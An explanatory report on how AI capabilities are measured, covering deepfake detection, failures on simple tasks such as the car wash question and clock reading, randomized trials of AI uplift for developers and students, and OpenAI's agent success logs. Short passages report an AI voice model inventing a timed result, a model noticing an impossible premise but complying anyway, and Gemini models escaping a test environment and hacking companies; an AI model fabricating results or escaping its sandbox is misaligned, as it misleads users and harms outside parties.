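Public scores reveal less about other faults than they seem to. Artificial Analysis has prompts for legible text, counting, spatial relations, physics and human anatomy, but it scores them all by which output people prefer. If a prompt asks for five cups and the two models draw six and seven, one of them still wins the vote. The company also retires prompts on which the higher-rated model no longer wins more often than chance. This removes tasks that all the models have mastered, but can also remove tasks they all fail.

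Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports a 91-point gain over the company's previous model in the text category. Voters should therefore prefer the new model's pictures to the old model's about 63% of the time when the prompt includes text. This is good evidence of better lettering, but it doesn't show how often the model misspells words. Detailed requests are even harder, because a picture can fail on any of several requirements.

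People can spot generated video more easily when it shows physical events than when it shows a person talking to a camera. In *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Veo 3.1 the first frame and a description of real scenes in which objects moved. Forty people watched real and generated clips, each clip twice, and correctly judged whether they were real 78% of the time. In Shykula's data, the comparable figure for Veo's clips of people speaking is 62%.

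In one generated clip, juice pours from a dispenser but the liquid's level stays the same. People mostly watched the stream on the first viewing and looked more at the level on the second. Someone who sees the clip once while scrolling could easily miss the mistake.

In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues showed 50 people 300 clips from five other generators. On average, viewers rated 55% of the clips as realistic. Everyone who saw one clip of falling dominoes gave it the lowest possible rating. These ratings measure how real a clip looks, not whether it obeys the laws of physics.

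Automatic quality measures are a poor substitute for viewers. A program that used seven of them, including smooth motion and whether the subject stayed consistent, predicted 60% of the viewers' verdicts correctly, while always guessing "realistic" would have been right 55% of the time. Such measures can miss physical errors, as when juice pours smoothly from a dispenser that keeps its shape but the level of juice inside never drops.

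Diffusion models can produce convincing but wrong output partly because their training penalty covers the whole picture. Errors that change few pixels, such as a wrong digit on a chart or a juice level that doesn't drop when it should, add little to that penalty. A medical diagram can have perfect shading but a label on the wrong valve, and viewers who don't know the anatomy may prefer it to a plainer, correct diagram.

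### Automatic detectors

Detectors can work very well on the kinds of fakes they were built for. Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5% of the time on speech, much more often than their listeners. According to Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos*, one algorithm scored about 97% and another 79% on the faces that Pehlivanoglu's students could not tell apart.

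Detectors have the most difficulty with new generators. Shykula and colleagues tested nine video detectors trained on an older collection of manipulated faces. They scored each detector by how often it rated a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random real clip, so guessing scores 50%. The detectors scored 76% to 94% on another collection of face manipulations but only 44% to 70% on DF26. Retraining the best detector on clips from a single newer generator raised its score to at least 93% on three commercial generators but left it at 70% on Kling. In *HumanForge* (2026), a detector trained on Kling's clips classified 99% of them correctly but averaged 51% across all the generators tested.

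People and detectors also miss different fakes. Three of the nine detectors scored about 80% or more on the LTX clips that students could not distinguish from real footage. Eight did worse than guessing on Grok Imagine's clips, most of which the students caught. General-purpose chatbots are no replacement for people or detectors. In a test by the media analysis company NewsGuard, described in The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*, Grok missed 95% of videos made with OpenAI's Sora.

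Even a good detector raises many false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose one voice message in 100 is fake and a detector is right 94.5% of the time on both real and fake messages. Among 10,000 messages, it flags about 95 of the 100 fakes and 545 of the 9,900 real ones, so only about 15% of the messages it flags are fake.

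## Experiments that look for failures on simple tasks

Most tests measure how difficult a task a system can manage. Some researchers instead look for tasks that people find easy and systems get wrong. They may pose a question that seems too simple to get wrong, or take one that a model already answers correctly and change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options. If the model's answer changes, its original success was weaker evidence of ability than it appeared.

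These researchers tend to keep the questions that models fail, so scores on their tests aren't everyday failure rates. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) collected requests that have an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and plenty of numbers to calculate with. An AI model attempted each draft, and whenever it caught the problem, another model disguised the problem further. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models tested on the final 1,145 requests, avoiding the trap 54.8% of the time.

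### The car wash question

In February 2026, a Mastodon user asked four AI systems whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home (*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, 2026).

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models through Opper, a service that gives access to many AI models. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single run, 42 wrongly chose walking. Wunderlich then ran every model ten more times. Five models answered correctly all ten times, and 33 never did.

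The models were right in 106 of those 530 runs, or 20%, nearly the same as the 21% on the single run. But the repeats showed that some of the first correct answers were lucky guesses. Perplexity's Sonar had first chosen driving, arguing that walkers burn calories and growing food pollutes. In all ten reruns it made the same argument but chose walking.

The question is also harder for people than it sounds. Of 10,000 people given the same two options, 71.5% chose driving, about the same rate as GPT-5, which chose it in seven of ten runs.

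### Removing the reason to drive

A model can choose driving because the car has to be there, or just because it leans towards driving. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, separated the two by varying the distance. For seven open-weight models, they calculated

score = ln P(walk) − ln P(drive)

at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. A positive score favours walking. Nobody can wash a car that stayed at home, however near the car wash is, so the score should have been negative throughout and hardly changed with distance. Instead it fell as the distance grew, along a curve of much the same shape as the one for a trip to a coffee shop. Needing the car lowered the whole curve by a roughly constant amount. Six of the models switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

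The other model, GPT-OSS-120B, chose driving at every distance when the task required the car. Distance still mattered, but the model's preference for walking was weak even for a coffee shop 10 metres away, with a score of 0.9, or 71%. Needing the car lowered the score by about 2.5, to −1.6, or a 17% preference for walking. In Wunderlich's test, which used different wording and required a reason, the same model chose driving in one of ten runs.

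The study's best-known number is less reliable than its curves. R&D World reported that the first version found distance outweighed the goal by a factor of 8.7 to 38 in six open models. This factor is how much the score changes when researchers replace the words about distance, divided by how much it changes when they replace the words about washing the car. The current version, with seven models, gets that range only when the new words contradict the old ones. With neutral words, the factor is between 1.2 and 19, and Li and colleagues now base their conclusions on the curves.

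They also built 100 pairs of questions about everyday choices, in which a small edit to the original question removes the hidden requirement. For example, changing a couch to a lamp removes the need for a vehicle. They kept a pair only if at least four of five human raters agreed on the right action in each version. A model that always picks the cautious action, such as driving, gets every original question right and every edited one wrong. The table shows how often some of the ten models picked the cautious action, with differences calculated before rounding.

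| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 points |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 points |

Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but it often applied requirements that weren't there. The human figures are somewhat inflated because the same ratings were used to choose which pairs to keep in the test.

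Testing with pairs of requests, one with a trap and one without, also makes fixes look less effective. Wu and colleagues found that a few lines of extra instruction helped models avoid traps. But every request they used contained a trap, so a model that started treating every request as a trap would also score better. Li and colleagues tried three such instructions on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations made a model reliably better at telling the two versions apart, by four points.

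The best models have answered the original question reliably since February, but models were still failing on the wider set of questions in July, when Li and colleagues tested them on pairs of questions. GPT-5.4 chose correctly 47% of the time on questions where an object has to come along. The ten models chose driving only 46% of the time on average when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car. Neither study includes the models released in November, so it's unclear whether those still make the mistake.

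### Reading a clock

Alek Safar launched ClockBench in September 2025 with 180 pictures of analogue clocks. Models had to read the time and do tasks such as moving the hands by a given angle or converting to another time zone. Five people read 89.1% of the clocks correctly, while the best of 11 models read 13.3%. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) adds that the median error was three minutes for people and an hour for the best model.

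| | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| First results, September 2025 | 13.3% | 89.1% |
| AI Index, 2026 | 50.1% | 90.1% |
| Leaderboard, September 2026 | 66.7% | 90.7% |

Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes the AI Index, cited the 50.1% alongside a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad to illustrate jagged intelligence. Errors have fallen a great deal in a year, but the leading model as of September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum setting, still misread one clock in three, compared with fewer than one in ten for people.

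Image models also often fail to draw clocks that show the requested time. *It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026) tested 52 models by asking them to draw three clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. The 20 current models got all three right in 34% of pictures when the prompt gave the times in digits, and in 30% when it described where the hands should point. Supplying a drawn dial as a reference raised the share to 75%.

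### Rewording a question

AA-Symmetry, a test from Artificial Analysis (2026), has 440 variations of 120 questions, made by reordering the options, swapping their labels or negating a yes/no question. It is part of an index for decision models, which pick from a fixed set of options and give a probability for each. These models are used for jobs like sending a complaint to the right department.

A question scores zero if the model's top option changes between versions. Otherwise the score depends on how much the probability p of that option moves. Artificial Analysis first rescales p to account for guessing among K options:

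confidence = (p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

The score is 1 minus the gap between the highest and lowest confidence. If a yes/no answer has a probability of 0.9 in one version and 0.7 in another, the confidences are 0.8 and 0.4, and the score is 0.6.

In November 2026, Mammoth 27B kept the same answer on 99% of the questions after harmless changes of wording, Drex Max v1.1 on 91%, GLiDE v1.2 on 88% and Clef on 67%. Mammoth's result is less impressive because much of its consistency came from answering "I don't know" every time.

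So the problem persists in specialised late-2026 models. The announcement gives no such figures for frontier systems like Claude Fable 5.2, which are much larger and can reason before answering. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) had earlier general-purpose models choose between two candidates for a promotion, a loan or a university place, and most tended to prefer whichever candidate came first.

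### What might cause the failures

One explanation is that training favors tasks whose answers a program can check. This fits the rapid progress in mathematics and programming, but it doesn't fully explain the failures at clock reading. Anyone can generate unlimited clock pictures labeled with the correct time, yet models still couldn't read them in 2025. Developers also have to choose to train on the task. Illingworth thinks the gap narrowed because someone had turned clock reading into a benchmark. That is plausible but hard to confirm, since developers seldom publish what they train on.

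One researcher looked for a similar pattern within METR's task suite. The researcher had GPT-5.4 rate each task on about 25 features, such as whether an agent can easily check its own score and whether known methods are enough, and compared the ratings with how much better or worse four models did than the task's length predicted. The three features that seemed most promising beforehand had small effects, one of them in the opposite direction from what was expected. Of the other features, only whether known methods are enough was statistically significant, and only barely, on one of three measures.

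This result counts against tidy theories of jaggedness. It is weaker evidence against the checking explanation in general, because nearly all of METR's tasks are software tasks that a program can score. Comparing them reveals little about the difference between debugging and, say, judging a research proposal. The researcher still believes in the "capabilities spike" and suspects it has several overlapping causes.

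Some tasks are also rare in the training data, or appear there in only one form. Popular Science's *Why does AI suck at making clocks?* points out that advertisements nearly always show watches at 10:10. If models copy that pattern, their errors should tend toward 10:10, and they do. When Cazzaniga's prompt gave no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the pictures.

The car wash errors seem to come from reliance on surface cues more than from missing knowledge. Walking is the sensible answer to most questions about a short trip, and *BrainBench* (2026) found that models averaged 40% on puzzles where a hidden physical requirement overrides the usual answer. The distance curves support this explanation, since distance still influenced the answers where it should have had no effect. When Wu and colleagues asked about the same facts without the distracting task, the models could often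 supply them. In 44% of the requests, GLM-5.1's responses identified the impossibility but still went along with the plan.

The way models encode text and images could explain other failures. A word may reach a model as two or three tokens, with no direct record of its letters. A picture often arrives in patches about 15 pixels wide. At 2:55, the tip of an hour hand 100 pixels long is only about 4 pixels from its 3:00 position. If the patches blur that difference, the model may answer 3:55, an hour too late.

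ClockBench offers some indirect support for the idea that these failures come from how images are encoded. Raising the reasoning budget didn't help much in the first tests, according to The Decoder. On a later leaderboard, Qwen 3-VL scored 39.4% in its ordinary version and 14.4% in its "thinking" version. This fits the encoding explanation, because more computation can't recover a detail that never reached the model. But a poor match between reasoning training and pictures would produce the same result.

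Missing context is the easiest cause to fix. When a TikTok user asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time a mile run and ended the timing seconds later, it reported 10 minutes and 12 seconds. R&D World quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that the voice model had no tool for starting a timer. Adding one would fix the timing, but the lack of a timer doesn't explain why the model made up a time instead of reporting that it couldn't measure one.

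But adding text to a prompt can also make answers less accurate. The developers of an interview-coaching program noticed that it answered the car wash question correctly, while the same kinds of models failed without the program. They traced this partly to a reasoning method in its instructions. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that the method succeeded every time in a 10-line prompt but at most 30% of the time in a 60-line prompt like those in real products.

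### Ambiguous questions and repaired gaps

IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* disputes that the car wash question exposes a failure of reasoning, and attributes the result partly to unclear intent. Someone who asks whether to walk seems to consider walking possible, so perhaps the car is already at the car wash. The wording does affect the answers. When Opper changed the choice to "walk to the car wash or take my car", all six models in its poll got it right.

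But the models' explanations are evidence against this reading. The wrong answers in Wunderlich's test were about short distances, fuel and the environment, and one had the user walk over and then drive the car through the wash. Models also went wrong in the test by Li and colleagues, which excluded scenarios that raters found debatable. Ambiguity probably explains some of the 28.5% of people who chose walking, and less of the models' errors.

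A better objection is that developers soon fix such gaps. On SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions and everyday puzzles, the best score rose from 41.7% for OpenAI's o1-preview to 76.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. A group of nine people scored 83.7%. GPT-5.2 got the car wash question wrong all ten times in February but got it right in a later Opper poll.

A famous question is a poor test of whether models have improved in general, because its answer is now all over the internet. Even so, many models still get it wrong. Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later poll of 35 models that included small ones, found that 22 chose walking, the wrong answer, and 12 chose driving.

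### Whether unevenness is shrinking or moving

The measured weaknesses of AI systems are shrinking. Scores on clock reading rose from 13% to 67% in a year, and the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are almost solved. These gains don't fit the fixed pattern of strengths and weaknesses suggested by the phrase "jagged frontier", which an experiment with consultants made popular.

That trend exists partly because researchers choose tasks that current models fail, which leaves later models little room to do anything but improve. For the same reason, a new test of simple tasks will always show failures, however good the models have become. To measure whether unevenness is shrinking overall, researchers would have to choose a broad sample of tasks without considering how models perform on them, then retest models on that sample for years.

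Performance can become more uneven even when every score rises. Between 2025 and 2026, models went from reading almost no clocks to reading most of them, and in mathematics they went from Olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis. There is no common scale for judging which improvement was larger.

There are clearer signs that the failures are shifting from one kind of task to another. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the best of ten models on the paired questions, slightly ahead of the human raters, but avoided only 14.4% of the traps set by Wu and colleagues. In the paired questions, a model chooses between two possible actions, while in the traps it has to reject the whole request. A model can evidently learn to choose the right action without learning when to reject a request.

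Simple physical tasks also remain hard. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler) had models steer a real Toyota around a course of cones, with a person ready to brake. GPT-6 Astra got halfway on its first attempt and finished on its second, covering 135 metres in 5 minutes and 22 seconds, about a third of walking pace. Claude Fable 5.1 made three attempts and got at most 45% of the way.

With the newest models, complaints are more often about judgement. thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. Some users he quotes disagree and praise its clear, incisive answers. Such failures are harder to count than misread clocks, because two users can look at the same work and disagree about whether the model misunderstood the request.

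## Trials of people working with and without AI

Uplift is the change in what people achieve when they work with AI instead of without it. Test scores can't measure uplift because the model works alone in a test. A person using the model may ask for the wrong thing, accept a bad answer, or spend longer checking a good answer than the job would have taken by hand.

Comparing users with non-users doesn't show AI's effect either. If the lawyers in a firm who use AI finish more contracts than their colleagues, they may simply be keener or have easier contracts. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly choose who gets AI, or which tasks allow it. With enough people or tasks, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, including things nobody recorded, so a difference too large to be due to chance must come from access to AI. The result may not carry over to other people,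 tasks or tools.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports the best-known early trial, with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On a set of 18 realistic tasks, such as developing ideas for a new shoe, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks than those without it, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% better.

The researchers also set a task chosen to be beyond GPT-4's ability. Consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in. The spreadsheet alone suggested the wrong brand, so they had to notice details in the interview notes to answer correctly. About 84% of those without AI got it right, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it. A benchmark could have shown that GPT-4 got this task wrong, but not that it would mislead consultants who could have solved the task on their own.

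### Experienced developers in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) tested AI with 16 developers who knew their work unusually well. They had contributed to their open-source projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed AI on 136 tasks and banned it on 110. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their total working time, including time spent on changes that a reviewer asked for. Setting the task list in advance avoided a problem with earlier studies, which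 often counted lines of code or submitted changes. AI can increase both without getting more work done.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers' forecasts implied 76 minutes with it, while economists predicted 61 minutes and machine-learning experts 62. After the study, the developers still believed that AI had cut the time to about 80 minutes, but the actual time was 119 minutes.

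The developers could predict fairly well which tasks would take longer, but they were wrong about how AI would affect those times. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and it slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complex. Good changes required a lot of unwritten knowledge that the models didn't have. The AI's output was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its work. Finally, the developers were too optimistic about AI, which probably led them to use it where it didn't help.

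These explanations are tentative because each rests on a small part of the data. The researchers found evidence against some obvious alternatives, such as developers being slowed by an unfamiliar editor or outdated models. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, but it remained unclear whether they were accepting slower work because it was easier. If they were, part of the lost time may have been worthwhile.

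The trial had only 16 developers and its interval begins at 2%, so it is decent evidence of a slowdown in this group but weak evidence about programmers in general. Someone starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code could have gained a lot from the same tools. The developers' own estimate of the effect was off by 39 percentage points, which matters beyond this group because most claims about AI and productivity come from people's own estimates.

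### Developers who would not work without AI

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks using newer tools. The table shows how allowing AI changed the time tasks took.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
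| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers went from a slowdown to an apparent speedup, but both of the later intervals include zero. METR also considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was banned.

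Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves half an hour on six of them and six hours on each of the other four, cutting the total from 100 hours to 73. If she withholds those four tasks from the trial, it will measure a saving of 5% instead of 27%. METR therefore thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, but it can't tell by how much. The developers' enthusiasm doesn't prove that the speedup was larger, since the first group had been enthusiastic about tools that slowed them down.

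METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have contributed to the problem. Agents also made time harder to measure, because a developer who starts an agent on one task and works on another while waiting cannot easily say how long the first one took.

METR is considering several other designs, each with a drawback. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules, but they cost more. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding the ones that suit AI, but the tasks would be less like their usual work. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would also prevent this, but it would deter even more of the keenest AI users.

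### What technical workers report

Researchers can run a survey without persuading people to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, how AI had changed their work. Respondents estimated the value of what they produced relative to what it would have been without AI, and the median was between 1.4 and 2 times across three differently worded questions. The median reported increase in speed was 3 times.

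Several facts cast doubt on the size of these gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually interested in AI. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier gap between what people believed and what was measured, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both were overstating their gains.

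Respondents also estimated their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, during the period when METR's first trial found a slowdown. The two results cover different people and measures, so they don't strictly conflict, but an estimate made from memory a year later can't outweigh measured times. The survey is better evidence that technical workers value AI than that it speeds them up, since the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep it for that month.

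### Task substitution

People who get AI do their old tasks faster and also start doing more of the tasks that AI speeds up. METR (2026) explains that, because of this task substitution, uplift can be measured in three different ways: the time saved on the tasks someone used to do, the time saved on the tasks they do now, and the increase in the value of their work.

In one of METR's examples, an engineer divides an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and changing code. Without AI, a document takes one hour and a code change takes five, so she averages four documents and 0.8 code changes a day. With AI, a code change takes one hour and a document still takes one, so she produces four of each.

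To compare the value of the two days, METR uses the formula

value = √(documents × code changes)

which fits work where documents are worth more when there is code to go with them, and the other way round.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed for the old day's work | 8 hours | 4.8 hours | 67% |
| Value of a day's work | 1.79 | 4.00 | 124% |
| Time needed for the new day's work | 24 hours | 8 hours | 200% |

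The engineer could correctly say that AI has made her three times as fast, because a day's work now would once have taken her three days. But she would never have spent 20 hours on four code changes before, so the value of her work has grown by much less. In METR's survey, the median gain was also larger for speed than for value.

The gap between time saved and value gained widens when AI can do a kind of work in almost no time. A researcher who has an agent build an interactive dashboard in ten minutes may have saved two weeks, but the gain in value is tiny if the dashboard hardly matters to the project. METR calls such jobs "Cadillac tasks".

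The value gain lies between the two time savings only if people divide their time sensibly and know how much AI helps with each task. The developers in the first trial were wrong even about the direction of the effect. Someone similarly mistaken could spend more time on tasks that AI slows down and produce less.

### AI tutors in three settings

Trials in education usually test what students can do without AI after they have used it, which can differ from what they can do with it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in later exams without it. A version limited to tutoring avoided this harm.

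These trials report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out students' scores are. A gain of 0.26 SD moves a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

**Sierra Leone.** Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a gain of that size in mathematics after eight weeks, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.49. The trial covered 1,763 students in 48 classrooms, half of which used Gemini in two lessons a week. Teachers planned the lessons, wrote starting questions, had students use Gemini in pairs and then led a class discussion. Students asked for direct answers in 5% of conversations. Google was evaluating its own product, but an outside organisation wrote and ran the tests.

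Stronger students gained more. Google estimates that a student who started one standard deviation (SD) above average would gain about 0.45 SD, and one who started one SD below would gain about 0.06 SD. The trial compared a package of devices, pair work and planned lessons with ordinary teaching, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the AI.

Oreopoulos and Low studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee over two years. In each school, they randomly chose which grades would use Khan Academy's practice software with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in remedial mathematics sessions. Khanmigo gives hints and asks questions instead of supplying answers. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Studies of the same software without AI imply similar gains, but they didn't use random assignment.

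Nearly every student tried Khanmigo, but the typical student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Few students discussed their mistakes with the tutor, so the trial provides little evidence of how much they would learn by doing so.

Liu, Sweet and colleagues tested an AI tutor at the University of Maryland with 2,379 students and 30 instructors (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). Within the same course, sections with access to the tutor had final grades 0.37 standard deviations (SD) lower than sections without it. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 SD, which could more easily be due to chance. Students with access were also much less active on the university's learning website.

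Playtech's *AI la facultate* puts the drop within courses at 4.12 points out of 100 and reports that only 14.63% of students with access ever used the tutor. If those users accounted for the entire drop, they would have lost an average of about 28 points each, which is hard to believe. In Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026), the university's provost suggests that offering the tutor may have led students to think AI was acceptable and to use other AI tools. The trial had only 30 instructors, so some of the difference could also be due to chance.

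### Whether guidance explains the difference

The results may differ because AI helps when teachers direct its use and does little good, or harm, when students simply get access. The three trials also differ in age group, subject and country, so comparing them can't establish this. Gallegos offers more direct evidence from a trial at a Chilean university that varied the guidance students received. Students who were advised on how to use a course assistant for learning scored 0.21 SD higher on the final exam, and the advice made them use it more like a tutor.

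A larger trial fits the same explanation. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tools that instructors designed for their own classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics. The tools included practice tutors, coaches that asked questions and simulated business clients. Among 7,200 students, scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 SD, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.59. The researchers credit the instructors' knowledge of their classes. That is plausible, but no classes used a centrally designed tool for comparison, and instructors who volunteer to build their own tools may be unusually committed.

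AI can worsen results even when a professional is in charge of using it. KIRO 7's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* describes a trial with 193 teachers in Turkey, some of whom got an AI assistant for preparing lessons and exams. Students of the teachers with the assistant became less motivated. Their average achievement didn't change, but it fell for teachers whose students had lower marks before the trial. The lead researcher suspects that stronger teachers revise the AI's drafts while weaker ones use them as they are, but nobody observed the lessons to check.

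### How quickly the results age

A careful trial can take a year or more to plan, run and publish, and the models change in the meantime. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models in METR's first developer trial, had a time horizon of about an hour, compared with up to 27 hours for public models now. The Maryland results came out in October 2026, but the tutor used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. In Sierra Leone, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro during the trial.

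The 19% slowdown therefore can't be used to predict how much Claude Fable 5.2 would speed up or slow down a developer. Findings about people's behavior may stay relevant longer, since a better model doesn't help a student who never asks it anything, and a faster agent doesn't make its user better at judging how much time it saves. But product changes can also alter people's habits. After finding that students weren't seeking Khanmigo's help, Khan Academy redesigned it in 2026 to start automatically during practice, so the Tennessee results mostly reflect an earlier version that students had to open themselves.

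## Records of AI agents at work inside companies

AI companies keep logs of what their own staff ask agents to do. Unlike a trial, these logs cover current models and real work, and nobody has to give up AI to produce them. But they have no comparison group, and the company decides which figures to publish.

OpenAI has released the most detailed figures, in two reports with the main title *Research acceleration*. The September 2026 report covers success rates from January to July and explains how the company counted successes. The November report, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, gives results up to October.

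### How OpenAI counted successes

The records come from coding agents that OpenAI's research staff used in their daily work, so the tasks are whatever the staff needed done. "Researcher" here includes people who manage projects or build infrastructure. For the September figures, an AI classifier judged whether the agent had done what the researcher requested. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long each would take a person.

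OpenAI left tasks with uncertain outcomes out of its success rate. Suppose agents clearly succeed at 40 of 100 tasks, clearly fail at 40, and the other 20 are uncertain. The published success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%.

The successes in the September figures include tasks in which people intervened. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If agents succeeded at 60% of such tasks, they would have completed fewer than 30% by themselves.

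The November figures count only tasks that agents completed without human intervention, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI also updated its method between the two reports, so the September rates can't be compared directly with these:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
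| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. Their odds of success almost tripled on the shorter tasks and rose 3.6-fold on the longer ones.

### Which jobs agents finish

Success varied widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), one for technical questions and one for environments.

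| Type of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Inference and serving code runs finished models for users. It has the lowest rate, which is surprising because models do very well on many programming benchmarks. One likely reason is that this code is specialised and has to be fast as well as correct. Much of what a programmer needs to know about it may also not be written down, as in the large projects where AI slowed down experienced developers in METR's first trial.

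Monitoring may be easier than its length suggests. Someone who watches a training run for three hours spends much of that time waiting, and an agent that checks the same numbers every few minutes needs less skill than it would for three hours of continuous work. The types of work may also differ in length, which could explain some of the spread.

In broader categories of work, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis and 43% of work on research infrastructure between August and October, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The article adds that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

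A success rate is also a poor measure of side effects. Agents have taken unintended actions on real websites and other outside systems. In one case, Gemini models escaped their test environment and hacked three companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*.

### Changes in what researchers delegate

OpenAI warns that some of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). Grouping tasks by length doesn't rule this out, because three hours of monitoring and three hours of work on serving code fall into the same group.

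Suppose researchers delegate only these two types of work, and agents succeed at 79% of monitoring requests and 25% of serving code requests all year. If monitoring grows from 20% to 60% of all requests, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 57%, even though the agents haven't improved at either type of work.

There is some evidence that the mix of tasks changed. OpenAI's September report found notable growth between January and August in technical help and monitoring, the two types of work with the highest success rates. But it also found that researchers were delegating more high-level and long tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate. The agents' real improvement could therefore be larger or smaller than the figures suggest. Models also improved a great deal on fixed benchmarks during 2026, so the change in tasks probably doesn't explain most of the rise in success rates.

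### Heavy use and human ideas

In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, 62% more than in September. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Infobae reports that agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, 11 times as much as in May.

These figures measure how much work the agents do, not how much that work helps. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had grown too. The company expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

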